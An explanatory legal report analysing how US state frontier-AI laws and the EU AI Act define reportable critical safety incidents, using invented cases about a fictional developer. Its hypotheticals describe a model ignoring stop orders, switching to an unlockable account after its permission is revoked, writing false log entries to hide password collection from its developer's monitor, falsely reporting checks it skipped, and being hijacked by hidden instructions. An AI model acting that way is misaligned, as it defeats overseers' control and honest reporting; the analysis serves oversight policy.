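# What Counts as a "Critical Safety Incident": Legal Definitions of Reportable Frontier AI Incidents

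## Why reporting laws need a definition, and what it is made of

California, New York and Illinois require AI developers to report to the state certain events involving their frontier models, called critical safety incidents. Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The reporting requirement is part of broader transparency laws that also make developers publish safety documents. The European Union's AI Act has a comparable requirement for "serious incidents". All four laws are recent, and as of December 2026 only California's and the EU's are in operation.

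Officials will find out about an explosion at a chemical plant even if the company doesn't report it, but many failures of AI models leave no trace outside the developer's own systems. If an intruder copies a model's weights (the numbers set by training that make the model work), the developer holds the logs. If a model evades its monitoring while staff use it for internal research, only the developer can notice. A reporting duty requires developers to tell the government about incidents like these, which it would otherwise not learn about.

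California's legislature set out this purpose in the findings that open its statute, SB 53. As reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the findings state that timely reports keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if models develop capabilities that threaten the public. New York's legislature adopted the same finding in 2026 but dropped the words about assessing and responding. In the amending bill published by the New York State Senate, reporting lets the government "monitor effectively". In both states, the office that receives developers' reports must review them and produce an anonymised yearly summary for the governor and the legislature. It may also forward reports to other agencies, but neither law lets it halt a model on the basis of a report.

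How much a government learns from incident reports depends on how the law defines a reportable incident. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a developer's staff have to compare the event with the statutory definition before filing. If the event doesn't meet the definition, the company may lawfully leave it unreported. Individual reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the yearly summaries draw only on reviewed incidents, so a narrow definition could produce an empty summary for a year with many failures. A wide definition would give officials more reports to read. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the New York office responsible for these reports had only just hired its first full-time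 employee.

### The laws and their status

California acted first, when its governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law's reporting duty has applied since 1 January 2026.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. She signed on the understanding that a second bill would change the first, a New York practice known as a chapter amendment. That second bill became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. It repealed the original text, added a new Article 44-B to the General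 Business Law with definitions close to California's, and moved the starting date to 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed on 7 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes a law that is modelled largely on the other two and adds a compulsory yearly audit by an independent third party. The European Union's AI Act had already entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

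| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must report | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Every frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from 1 January 2027 | Every frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large frontier developers only |
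| SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from 1 January 2027, with the audit and safety-framework duties from 2028 | Every frontier developer | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| AI Act (European Union) | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk"; separate rules for high-risk systems | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities | For general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

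Developers and members of the public can already report critical safety incidents to California confidentially, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

New York is still building its system. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the Department of Financial Services said that the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large frontier developers must use it to register by 1 January. New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires them to identify their owners and three contact persons, and allows a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a filing is missing. The statute also requires the office to set up a separate mechanism for reporting incidents, open to both developers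 and the public. The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, enforces the reporting duty. On 17 November she announced a dedicated unit, which will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million by definition, so California's maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeat violation is less than 0.6%. The European maximum is at least 3%. In California and New York, smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report as large ones, but the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers.

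The state laws also face federal opposition. The December 2025 executive order announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House official told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. Under the state laws, each office that receives reports may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with substantially equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer may then follow those standards instead of the state's.

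### The parts of a definition

Six elements determine whether an event is reportable: the covered actor, the covered model, the kind of event, the harm or risk required, the causal link and the exclusions. New York's version has all six, spread across several places in the article, with most in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026).

The covered actor is the frontier developer, a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. "Person" includes individuals, companies and associations, but not governmental organisations. A bank or hospital that only rents a frontier model has no duty to report what the model does there. The covered model is the frontier model, which under a separate section of the article must be developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

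The statute lists four kinds of event, any one of which satisfies this part of the definition. They concern access to model weights, catastrophic risk that turns into harm, loss of control, and models that deceive their developer. The harm required varies by kind. A single bodily injury can be enough for two of them, while the threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

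The causal link is the connection between the event and the harm, and New York words it inconsistently. Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it "results in" death or injury, and loss of control only if it is "causing" death or injury. The definition of catastrophic risk requires only that the developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the harm. A model is seldom the only cause of an injury, so a dispute over whether an event was reportable could easily depend on which of these verbs applies.

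Some exclusions cover particular organizations. New York exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Other exclusions narrow a single term. For instance, a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage, and the part of the definition on deceptive models does not cover deception that a test was designed to provoke.

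The reporting trigger, which is separate from all six elements, is the knowledge that starts the deadline. The deadline starts in California when the developer discovers the incident, and in New York when the developer determines or reasonably believes that one has occurred. An intrusion in March that leads to a death that month is a critical safety incident from then on, even if the developer learns of it in June and the report is therefore due later.

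### An invented example

Suppose a company called Norvale, with revenue of $80 million a year, has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. A New York hospital rents the model to adjust infusion pumps overnight. One night the model keeps raising doses after a nurse orders it to stop, and two patients suffer injuries.

Norvale is a frontier developer and the model is a frontier model. Ignoring an order to stop is a plausible case of "loss of control", which the statute does not define. Two people have bodily injuries, and the loss-of-control provision sets no minimum number of victims. If the model's commands caused the overdoses, the causal requirement is also met. None of the exclusions applies. Norvale must therefore report to DIGIT. The hospital may report as a member of the public but does not have to. If Norvale does not report, it breaks the law, but its revenue is too low for the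 Attorney General to seek the civil penalty.

Changing any one fact can take the event out of the definition. If a jammed valve would have delivered the same overdose regardless of what the model did, there would be no causal link. If the model had obeyed every order but miscalculated the dose, the patients would be just as badly hurt, but there would be no loss of control, and the definition's other categories do not cover an ordinary error that injures two people. If a university in the state had trained the model for academic research on AI, there would be no covered actor.

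Suppose instead that the nurse pulls the plug before the extra doses reach anyone. The event is now a near miss, meaning it could have caused harm of the relevant kind but did not. Three of the four limbs of New York's definition require realised harm, meaning injury, death or damage that has actually happened. The fourth, on models that deceive their developer, can apply without such harm, but it requires materially increased catastrophic risk. Norvale would therefore have nothing to report, even though the model behaved in the same way and the fault that made it ignore the nurse is still there.

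### What the thresholds leave out

The compute threshold excludes more events than any other part of the definition, because it applies regardless of what happened. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips running without pause would need about 116 days. If Norvale had used 9 × 10^25 operations, the injuries to the two patients would not be reportable under any of the three state laws. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the threshold, and New York's reporting section has no such clause. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

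Training compute measures the effort that went into a model, which may not correspond closely to how dangerous the model is. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

The threshold also leaves some cases unclear. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an existing model count towards the total, but a frontier developer is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the threshold amount. On the most natural reading, a small firm that lightly retrains another company's published model is not a frontier developer, even though the result is a frontier model. If that retrained version injures someone, the firm has no duty to report, and it is unclear whether the incident pertains to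 one of the original developer's "own" models. A similar problem arises during training. Anyone who has started a large enough run counts as a frontier developer, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A lawyer could argue that a model halfway through its run is not yet a frontier model, and that an incident at that stage does not count.

The revenue threshold does not affect whether an event is a critical safety incident. In New York, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must register and publish a safety framework, and they can be penalized by the Attorney General, but frontier developers of every size must report incidents.

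California will review these thresholds regularly. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but this requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. In New York, DIGIT's yearly reports, which begin in 2028, may recommend changes to any part of the article.

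## The four events New York counts as critical safety incidents

New York's definition of a critical safety incident lists four events, any one of which is enough. In the codified text published by the New York State Senate, section 1420(4) gives each event its own clause, lettered (a) to (d). An event qualifies only if it meets every element of its clause.

| Limb | Elements | Harm needed | Important words with no definition |
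|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Model weights | Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights; the act is unauthorised; death or bodily injury results | Yes, to at least one person | "unauthorized", "results in", "bodily injury" |
| (b) Catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk exists; it materialises; harm results | Yes, though the amount is open to dispute | "materialization", "harm" |
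| (c) Loss of control | Control of a frontier model is lost; the loss causes death or bodily injury | Yes, to at least one person | "loss of control", "causing", "bodily injury" |
| (d) Deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques; it uses them against its developer; the aim is to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring; the setting is not a test designed to produce this behaviour; the manner demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | "deceptive techniques", "subvert", "materially increased" |

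*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that a clause like the one on deception determines whether an event that precedes harm is reportable.

Article 44-B defines sixteen terms, including "model weight", "deploy" and "property", but none of the words in the last column of the table. DIGIT, the state office that will receive the reports, could define them. Section 1429 of the amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, allows it to adopt rules to implement the article. Without such a rule, a developer's lawyers have to choose a reading and defend it if the Attorney General disagrees. Developers in California are in a similar position, since Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page contains no guidance on the undefined words.

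### Stolen or altered model weights

The event involving model weights covers access to them, modification of them, and exfiltration, which means copying them out of the developer's systems. It is not entirely clear whether "unauthorized" describes all three acts or only "access". If it describes only "access", any modification of the weights that results in a death would count, including the developer's own routine retraining. Applying the word to all three is more natural because they share one object. The article's section on safety frameworks supports this reading, since it requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The mention of internal parties also suggests that an employee who uses a valid login to copy the weights for a competitor has done something unauthorized.

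If a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, it has authorised the access, so a crime committed with a downloaded copy would normally fall outside this part of the definition. But a licence might forbid certain changes, and a lawyer could argue that a user who made them modified the weights without authorisation. New York's negotiators expected some reports about models that outsiders had altered. Governor Hochul's signing memo (reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025) said that a report on a model modified by "an unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The reporting section of the final law has no such sentence, although it lets developers amend a report when they learn more.

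Access to the weights is also different from access to the model. A criminal who queries a model with a stolen password, or who trains an imitation on its answers, does not obtain the weights.

The hardest words to interpret in this limb are "results in". Copying a file does not injure anyone, so someone must later run the model and use it to cause harm. A strict reading would require the theft to lead to the injury without any independent decision in between, but then the limb would cover almost nothing. A looser reading would require only that the injury would not have happened without the theft, regardless of who acted later. The loosest reading would count any contribution, but it has the weakest support in the text, because the legislature wrote "materially contribute" in the definition of catastrophic risk and could have used the same words here.

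Section 1427, an enforcement provision that also bears on causation, preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that another person or factor may be responsible for harm "resulting from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident". A company could use this to blame the thief, or whoever bought the stolen copy. But the wording implies that an event can be a critical safety incident even if someone other than the developer is responsible for the harm, which favours the looser reading.

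Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a model from Norvale, the invented company, removes its safety training and sells the modified model to a criminal gang. The gang uses it to break into a hospital's network. Ventilators on one ward stop, and a patient dies. If the gang could not have carried out the attack without the stolen model, the theft resulted in the death on the looser reading, and Norvale must report it. If the gang would have succeeded just as easily with other software, the theft made no difference to the death, and this part of the definition does not cover it.

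Now suppose that the intruder copies the same file but no injury follows. This could be among the worst security failures a frontier developer can have, because the thief can run the model indefinitely without the developer's monitoring and Norvale has no way to recall the copy. It is still not a critical safety incident:

- The weights limb does not apply, because the theft has not resulted in death or bodily injury.
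- The catastrophic risk limb does not apply, because no risk has turned into harm.
- The loss-of-control limb does not apply, because even if losing a copy counts as losing control of the model, it has injured nobody.
- The deception limb does not apply, because a human intruder took the weights and the model deceived nobody.

Norvale therefore has no duty under Article 44-B to tell DIGIT about the theft, though other laws may require it to tell someone. If the gang uses its copy a year later and a person dies, the theft becomes a critical safety incident at that point. Norvale could detect the theft in its own logs, but it may never learn of the death, because the copy would be running on somebody else's computers.

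### Catastrophic risk that turns into harm

One of the four events is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". What this covers depends mostly on the separate definition of catastrophic risk, which combines a threshold for deaths, injuries and property damage with a short list of things the model must be doing.

This limb covers two situations that the others miss. The first is a model doing what its user asks. If a model helps a user with a biological weapon, nobody has taken the weights or lost control of the model, and the model has not deceived its developer. The second is an event that destroys property without injuring anyone, since the limbs on weights and loss of control do not cover property damage.

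It is unclear how much harm has to happen before a catastrophic risk has "materialized". On a strict reading, the risk is of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so it materializes only when losses pass one of those figures. On a wider reading, it materializes when the dangerous event happens and causes any harm. One argument for the wider reading is that this part of the definition sets no minimum for "harm".

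Suppose a user tells Norvale's model to disable a region's ambulance dispatch system, then leaves it to work alone. Norvale's own tests had shown the model could carry out such an attack. The system goes down, ambulances do not arrive, and 51 people die. This is a critical safety incident on either reading. If engineers restore the system before anyone is harmed, the near miss does not count on either reading.

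If exactly 50 people die and nobody else is seriously injured, the two readings give different answers. The threshold is "more than fifty people", so on the strict reading the catastrophic risk has not materialised. The other limbs do not apply, because the model followed its user's instructions, used authorised weights and did not deceive Norvale. A cyberattack that killed 50 people would then fall outside the definition, even though a single broken bone can satisfy the limb on loss of control. The strict reading fits the wording better, but a court might hesitate to accept that result in a law meant to inform the government about threats to public safety.

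### Loss of control

The next limb covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The statute doesn't specify whose control matters, how long the loss must last or what it consists of. At least three readings are possible:

- **Escape.** Neither the developer nor the user can stop the model, at least for a time.
- **Disobedience.** The model ignores an order or a limit set by someone entitled to direct it, even if that person could still switch it off.
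- **Any departure from intended direction.** The people responsible for the model no longer direct what it does, for whatever reason, including an outsider taking it over.

The widest reading of "loss of control" matters most for hijacked models. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that a model will read, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. The user has then lost control in an ordinary sense, but the model has not evaded anyone. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so the model itself must do the evading, and the control must belong to the developer or user. The loss-of-control limb has neither requirement. A lawyer could argue that the legislature chose the broader phrase deliberately and that it includes hijacking.

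California's statute, however, offers some evidence that "loss of control" does not cover a hijacked model. Its findings refer to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", and list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Hacking and biological attacks are malicious uses, so loss of control appears to be the example of a malfunction, and a hijacked model has not obviously malfunctioned. New York's legislature copied this finding but left out the examples, so a New York court would have to look to California's statute for this evidence.

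Even the widest reading of "loss of control" must exclude some unwanted results. Otherwise, any fatal mistake by a model would be reportable, and the word "control" would add nothing to the clause.

Suppose Norvale's model operates a crane in a Brooklyn warehouse, and a supervisor revokes its permission to move loads. The model switches to a maintenance account that the supervisor cannot lock and keeps moving loads for four minutes. During that time, a pallet falls and breaks a worker's wrist. This case falls just inside the limb because it is a loss of control on all three readings and one broken wrist is enough harm.

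If the pallet misses the worker and destroys $40 million of medical equipment, the event falls outside this limb, which does not count property damage, even though the model behaved in the same way. The limb on catastrophic risk does count property damage, but on the strict reading only above $1 billion. On the wider reading, a smaller loss would be enough, but only if a catastrophic risk already existed, and one crane in a warehouse is unlikely to pose one.

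### Whether bodily injury includes mental harm

Suppose instead that the pallet misses the worker, who has no physical injury but develops a panic disorder and cannot return to work. Whether the event is reportable depends on what "bodily injury" means. This matters especially for language models, which mostly affect people through words.

Article 44-B uses three phrases for injury. The clauses on model weights and loss of control use "bodily injury", the definition of catastrophic risk uses "serious injury", and a separate duty to warn the authorities within 24 hours uses "serious physical injury". The contrast suggests that a bodily injury does not have to be serious, so a cut or a bruise would probably count. "Bodily" might also be broader than "physical", though legislatures often use the two words interchangeably.

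New York's highest court has read "bodily injury" both to include and to exclude purely mental injury, in cases that did not involve AI. In 1984 part of a ceiling collapsed in a Manhattan apartment. The two tenants sued without alleging any physical injury or contact, and a jury awarded them $400,000 for personal injuries, including emotional distress. The owners' insurance policy covered "bodily injury", which it defined as "bodily injury, sickness or disease". In *Lavanant v General Accident Insurance* (Kaye, 1992), the court unanimously held that the term was ambiguous, resolved the doubt against the insurer and concluded that the policy covered purely mental injury.

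The same opinion distinguished an earlier case, *Rosman v Trans World Airlines*, about a treaty that limited airlines' liability. The treaty covered death, wounding and "any other bodily injury", and the court had held that this wording excluded mental injury with no bodily manifestation.

The wording of Article 44-B is closer to the treaty's, because it pairs "bodily injury" with "death" and does not mention sickness or disease. The rule that doubts count against the insurer also does not apply to a reporting statute. But Kaye also relied on the treaty's age and its purpose of limiting liability, whereas Article 44-B is a recent law meant to give officials information. The physical reading looks stronger overall, but a developer that relied on it would be taking some risk.

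White and Williams' *Is Emotional Injury "Bodily Injury?"* (2011), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the vast majority of courts that have considered similar insurance policies exclude purely emotional injury, and that New York is a notable exception. Many of the courts that exclude it take an intermediate position and include emotional injury that has physical symptoms, which has led to litigation over lost sleep, hair loss and shaking. A federal appeals court declined to apply the New York ruling to a policy with a longer definition of bodily injury (NY Coverage Counsel, 2018).

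The physical reading has firmer support in California. In *69 F.3d 543*, a federal appeals court described "bodily injury" in liability policies under California law as unambiguously limited to physical injury and its consequences, and saw no reason to read the same words differently in a California statute. The warehouse worker's panic disorder could therefore count as a bodily injury in New York but not in California, even though both AI laws use the same phrase.

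### A model that deceives its developer

The deception limb has more elements than any other, and each of them can take an event out of the definition.

The model must use "deceptive techniques". This could require something like a purpose, where the model gives a false impression because doing so helps it get past a control. The words "to subvert" support this reading, since they connect the deception to an aim. On another reading, only behaviour matters, and a false log entry that misleads a monitoring system is deceptive whatever produced it. The difference matters because models often make false statements by mistake. A model might report a safety check it never ran, either to avoid the check or because it produced a plausible but wrong summary of its work. Developers cannot always tell these cases apart, so if purpose is required, they may often be unsure whether they have anything to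 report.

Subverting a control openly is not enough. For example, a model that switches off a monitoring program and accurately records doing so has not deceived anyone.

The deception must also be "against the frontier developer", and the controls or monitoring must be the developer's. Deceiving a customer, a member of the public or an outside auditor does not count by itself. This is narrower than the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes evading the control of a "developer or user". Most events covered by this part of the definition are therefore likely to come from the developer's own use of the model, or from systems it monitors for its customers.

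Another element excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". Developers deliberately build tests that prompt a model to deceive, and having to report every positive result would discourage them from running such tests. If a model unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of its programming skill, the event can still qualify, because that test was not designed to elicit deception. Deception during training can also qualify. But deception in a test designed to elicit it is not reportable under this part of the definition, no matter how dangerous the model appears to be.

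Finally, the deception must happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute sets no baseline for the increase. If a developer discovers that a model has been deceptive since its release, the developer's estimate of the risk goes up, but the risk itself may not have changed. "Demonstrates" suggests that revealing a risk can be enough, although "increased" suggests that something must have changed.

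It is also unclear how closely the deception must relate to a catastrophe. A model evading its developer's control is one route to catastrophic risk, and any successful deception of a monitoring system is some evidence that the model can do that. If this evidence were enough, almost any such deception would satisfy the final element, which would then have little purpose. A narrower reading requires a plausible connection between the particular deception and an event large enough to meet the catastrophic risk threshold. This makes the element a meaningful requirement, but it also lets a developer dismiss many cases as too minor.

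In a hypothetical case, a developer called Norvale uses its model internally to maintain software for its customers, one of which operates an electricity grid. For two weeks, the model writes false entries in the activity log that Norvale's monitoring program checks, to hide that it is collecting passwords for the grid's control systems. An engineer notices before anyone uses the passwords. Norvale has a critical safety incident to report even though nobody has been harmed, because the model deceived its developer's monitoring, outside a test, while gaining access that could contribute to a disaster.

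| Change to the facts | Critical safety incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model collects the passwords but records this accurately in the log | No | It has not used deceptive techniques |
| The model deceives the grid operator's monitoring but not Norvale's | No | The target is not the developer |
| Norvale planted the passwords to see whether the model would hide taking them | No | The test was designed to elicit the behaviour |
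| The model does the same thing during a test of its programming skill | Yes | The test was not designed to elicit deception |
| The false entries hide that the model skipped some slow checks on a payroll program | Probably not | The connection to catastrophic risk is weak |
| The entries are false because the model summarised its own work badly | Unclear | It depends on whether deception requires a purpose |

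The state may still learn of some events outside this category through other disclosures. Large frontier developers must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Their safety frameworks must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight during such use. But these summaries may contain much less detail than an incident report, and the duty to send them does not apply to Norvale because its revenue is too low.

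The deception limb also makes it unclear how to count incidents, because it describes "a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques" rather than an event or a harm, as the other limbs do. The false entries Norvale's model made over two weeks might be one incident or many. The number could affect the yearly statistics. For a large frontier developer, unlike Norvale, it could also affect the penalty for failing to report, because the maximum is higher for repeat violations. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count recurrences of the same failure as an open problem for incident reporting generally.

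### How the wording compares with California's

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists the same four events as New York, in the same words, with differences only in numbering, capitalization and punctuation. The two states' definitions of catastrophic risk, frontier model and model weight also match, except that New York writes out a few numbers in words. An event that meets the definition in one state should therefore meet it in the other, if courts read the words the same way and the model has the required connection to New York.

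The surrounding provisions could still lead to different readings. SB 53 instructs courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes", but New York's act does not. That instruction would help someone in California argue that 50 deaths are enough for a catastrophic risk to have materialised, or that a hijacked model is out of control. Only New York's act has the provision on blaming other people for the harm. It also gives DIGIT a general power to make rules, while the rulemaking power in SB 53's reporting section covers only the recognition of federal standards.

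California has a second, broader definition of the term. SB 53 added whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code, and the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines "critical safety incident" for those protections. This definition covers all foundation models, including those below the compute threshold for frontier models. Its provision on model weights includes "damage to, or loss of, property" as well as death and bodily injury. If a thief used Norvale's stolen weights to empty bank accounts, the theft would meet the weights provision in the Labor Code but not the one that governs reports to the state.

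The wider definition determines which employees count as "covered employees", but it does not require companies to report anything. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law explicitly protects them when they raise concerns about catastrophic risks. An employee who guards a model's weights against financially motivated theft could therefore be protected, even though a theft that causes only financial loss is not reportable under the part of the law on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's act has no whistleblower protections. The act therefore has no second definition.

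### Outdated and inaccurate summaries

Many descriptions of the New York law from December 2025 do not give the definition that will apply from January 2027. Lawmakers introduced the bill that replaced the June text on 6 January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lawyers who wrote about the law before then had the old text and the governor's memo, which used the term "critical safety incidents" but did not define it in the passage describing the agreement.

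JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a reportable event as one that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which was the test for a "safety incident" in the superseded text. Jones Walker, a law firm, lists events from the same text, including the theft or escape of model weights, and does not mention injury in that item. A reader relying on this list could conclude that Norvale must report stolen weights even if nobody is hurt. A table in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* gives New York's threshold as 100 or more deaths, which is also out of date. The phrases "critical harm" and "demonstrable evidence" are good signs that a summary describes the old law.

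Some later summaries also contain mistakes. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* correctly describes the two states' definitions as identical, but it adds "loss of property" to the loss-of-control event and says New York's new text includes the old "demonstrable evidence" test. The April 2026 alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* omits the deception event's exclusion for evaluations. It also places the words about materially increased risk in the definition of catastrophic risk, where they do not appear.

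Summaries of California's law have similar problems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists only three critical safety incidents, omitting deception. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) refers to loss of control of a "foundation model", which is the Labor Code's wording, not the reporting law's. The short summary in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes unauthorised transfer of the weights without the condition of death or injury, though the longer summary on the same page includes it. A developer that relied on the short summary would report thefts when the law doesn't require it. One that relied on the three-item list could miss deception, the only category that applies before anyone has suffered harm.

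## Catastrophic risk, the threshold inside the definition

The limbs on materialised harm and on deception both depend on a separate term, "catastrophic risk". Its definition, in section 1420(3) on the New York State Senate website, has five elements:

- There is a "foreseeable and material" risk.
- The risk comes from what a developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it, and this activity would "materially contribute" to harm.
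- The harm is large enough: either more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

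A risk must meet all five elements to be catastrophic. *California's SB 53*, a guide to the matching California definition by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, presents the casualty and damage figures and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. By that reading, any model that might slip out of its user's control would pose a catastrophic risk. Under the statute, such a model poses a catastrophic risk only if the harm could exceed the casualty or damage figure.

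### How likely the harm must be

The statute sets no probability threshold for a "foreseeable and material" risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes catastrophic risk under California's law as the "possibility" of the listed harm, but that is too broad, because almost any harm is possible. A one-in-ten chance is presumably material and a one-in-ten-million chance presumably isn't, but developers have to use their own judgement for anything in between. The statute also sets no time period. A 1% annual risk comes to about 5% over five years, so how dangerous a model looks could depend on the period its developer chooses.

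It is also unclear whose foresight matters. If Norvale, the invented company, never tests its model's hacking skills, it may honestly fail to foresee a cyberattack. Courts often avoid rewarding such ignorance by asking what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen, and a New York court could do the same.

The words "materially contribute" set a fairly low bar for causation. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts them with New York's earlier bill, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. Under the current wording, a model can contribute materially even if a criminal carries out most of the acts that cause the harm. The developer may have done no more than deploy the model, which means making it available to someone else, so a customer's misuse can count.

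### Counting people, money and incidents

"More than fifty people" means at least 51, and deaths and serious injuries appear to count together. An attack that kills 40 people and seriously injures 11 others would therefore meet the casualty threshold. Casualties and property damage do not count together, so an event that kills exactly 50 people and destroys exactly $1 billion of property meets neither threshold.

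Property can be "tangible or intangible", so destroyed data and stolen account balances probably count alongside damaged buildings. The statute doesn't address response costs or the income a business loses while its systems are down, which can make up much of a cyberattack's total cost. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, which includes response costs and spending on defence. They warn that the estimate does not match the statutory figure, which covers only property damage from one incident.

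The single-incident requirement makes the legal threshold quite different from the way researchers usually measure risk. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected yearly harm for each type of attack:

*expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success*

Suppose criminals use one model for a million attempted frauds a year, 1% of which succeed, at $200,000 each. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but each fraud causes far less than $1 billion in harm. Suppose another model gives one group a 1% chance each year of carrying out a $1.5 billion attack on a payments network. The expected harm is only $15 million a year, but only this second model could pose a catastrophic risk.

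This difference has a large effect on Anterola and colleagues' results. In an illustrative calculation, they estimate that AI would add about $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm if the public had access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. About 73% of that comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which cause many small losses. The inputs are the researchers' assumptions, so the total is very uncertain, but a test that considers one incident at a time would miss most of the estimated harm.

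The statute has no rule for combining related events. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) identify the same gap in California's law and contrast it with EU rules that require financial firms to combine technology incidents with the same root cause. A self-spreading program that hits 200 companies overnight is probably a single incident. A fault that kills one patient in each of 60 hospitals over a year is harder to classify, because the deaths have a common cause but happen separately. How to count harm spread across many deployments of one model is an open problem for incident reporting in general, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

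### The three kinds of conduct

"Expert-level assistance" with a weapon could mean help as good as an expert would give, or help advanced enough to be useful to an expert. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California's bill, supports the first meaning. The committee explained that each listed capability would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. A search engine might direct someone to material on deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could guide that person through making a new pathogen.

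The list of weapons does not include conventional explosives, and a conventional bomb is not ordinarily a chemical weapon. Suppose Norvale's model gives a man step-by-step help building a truck bomb, and he kills 200 people with it. The man carried out the attack himself, so the model did not commit a crime without human oversight, and it never evaded anyone's control. Despite the 200 deaths, the event does not involve a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it.

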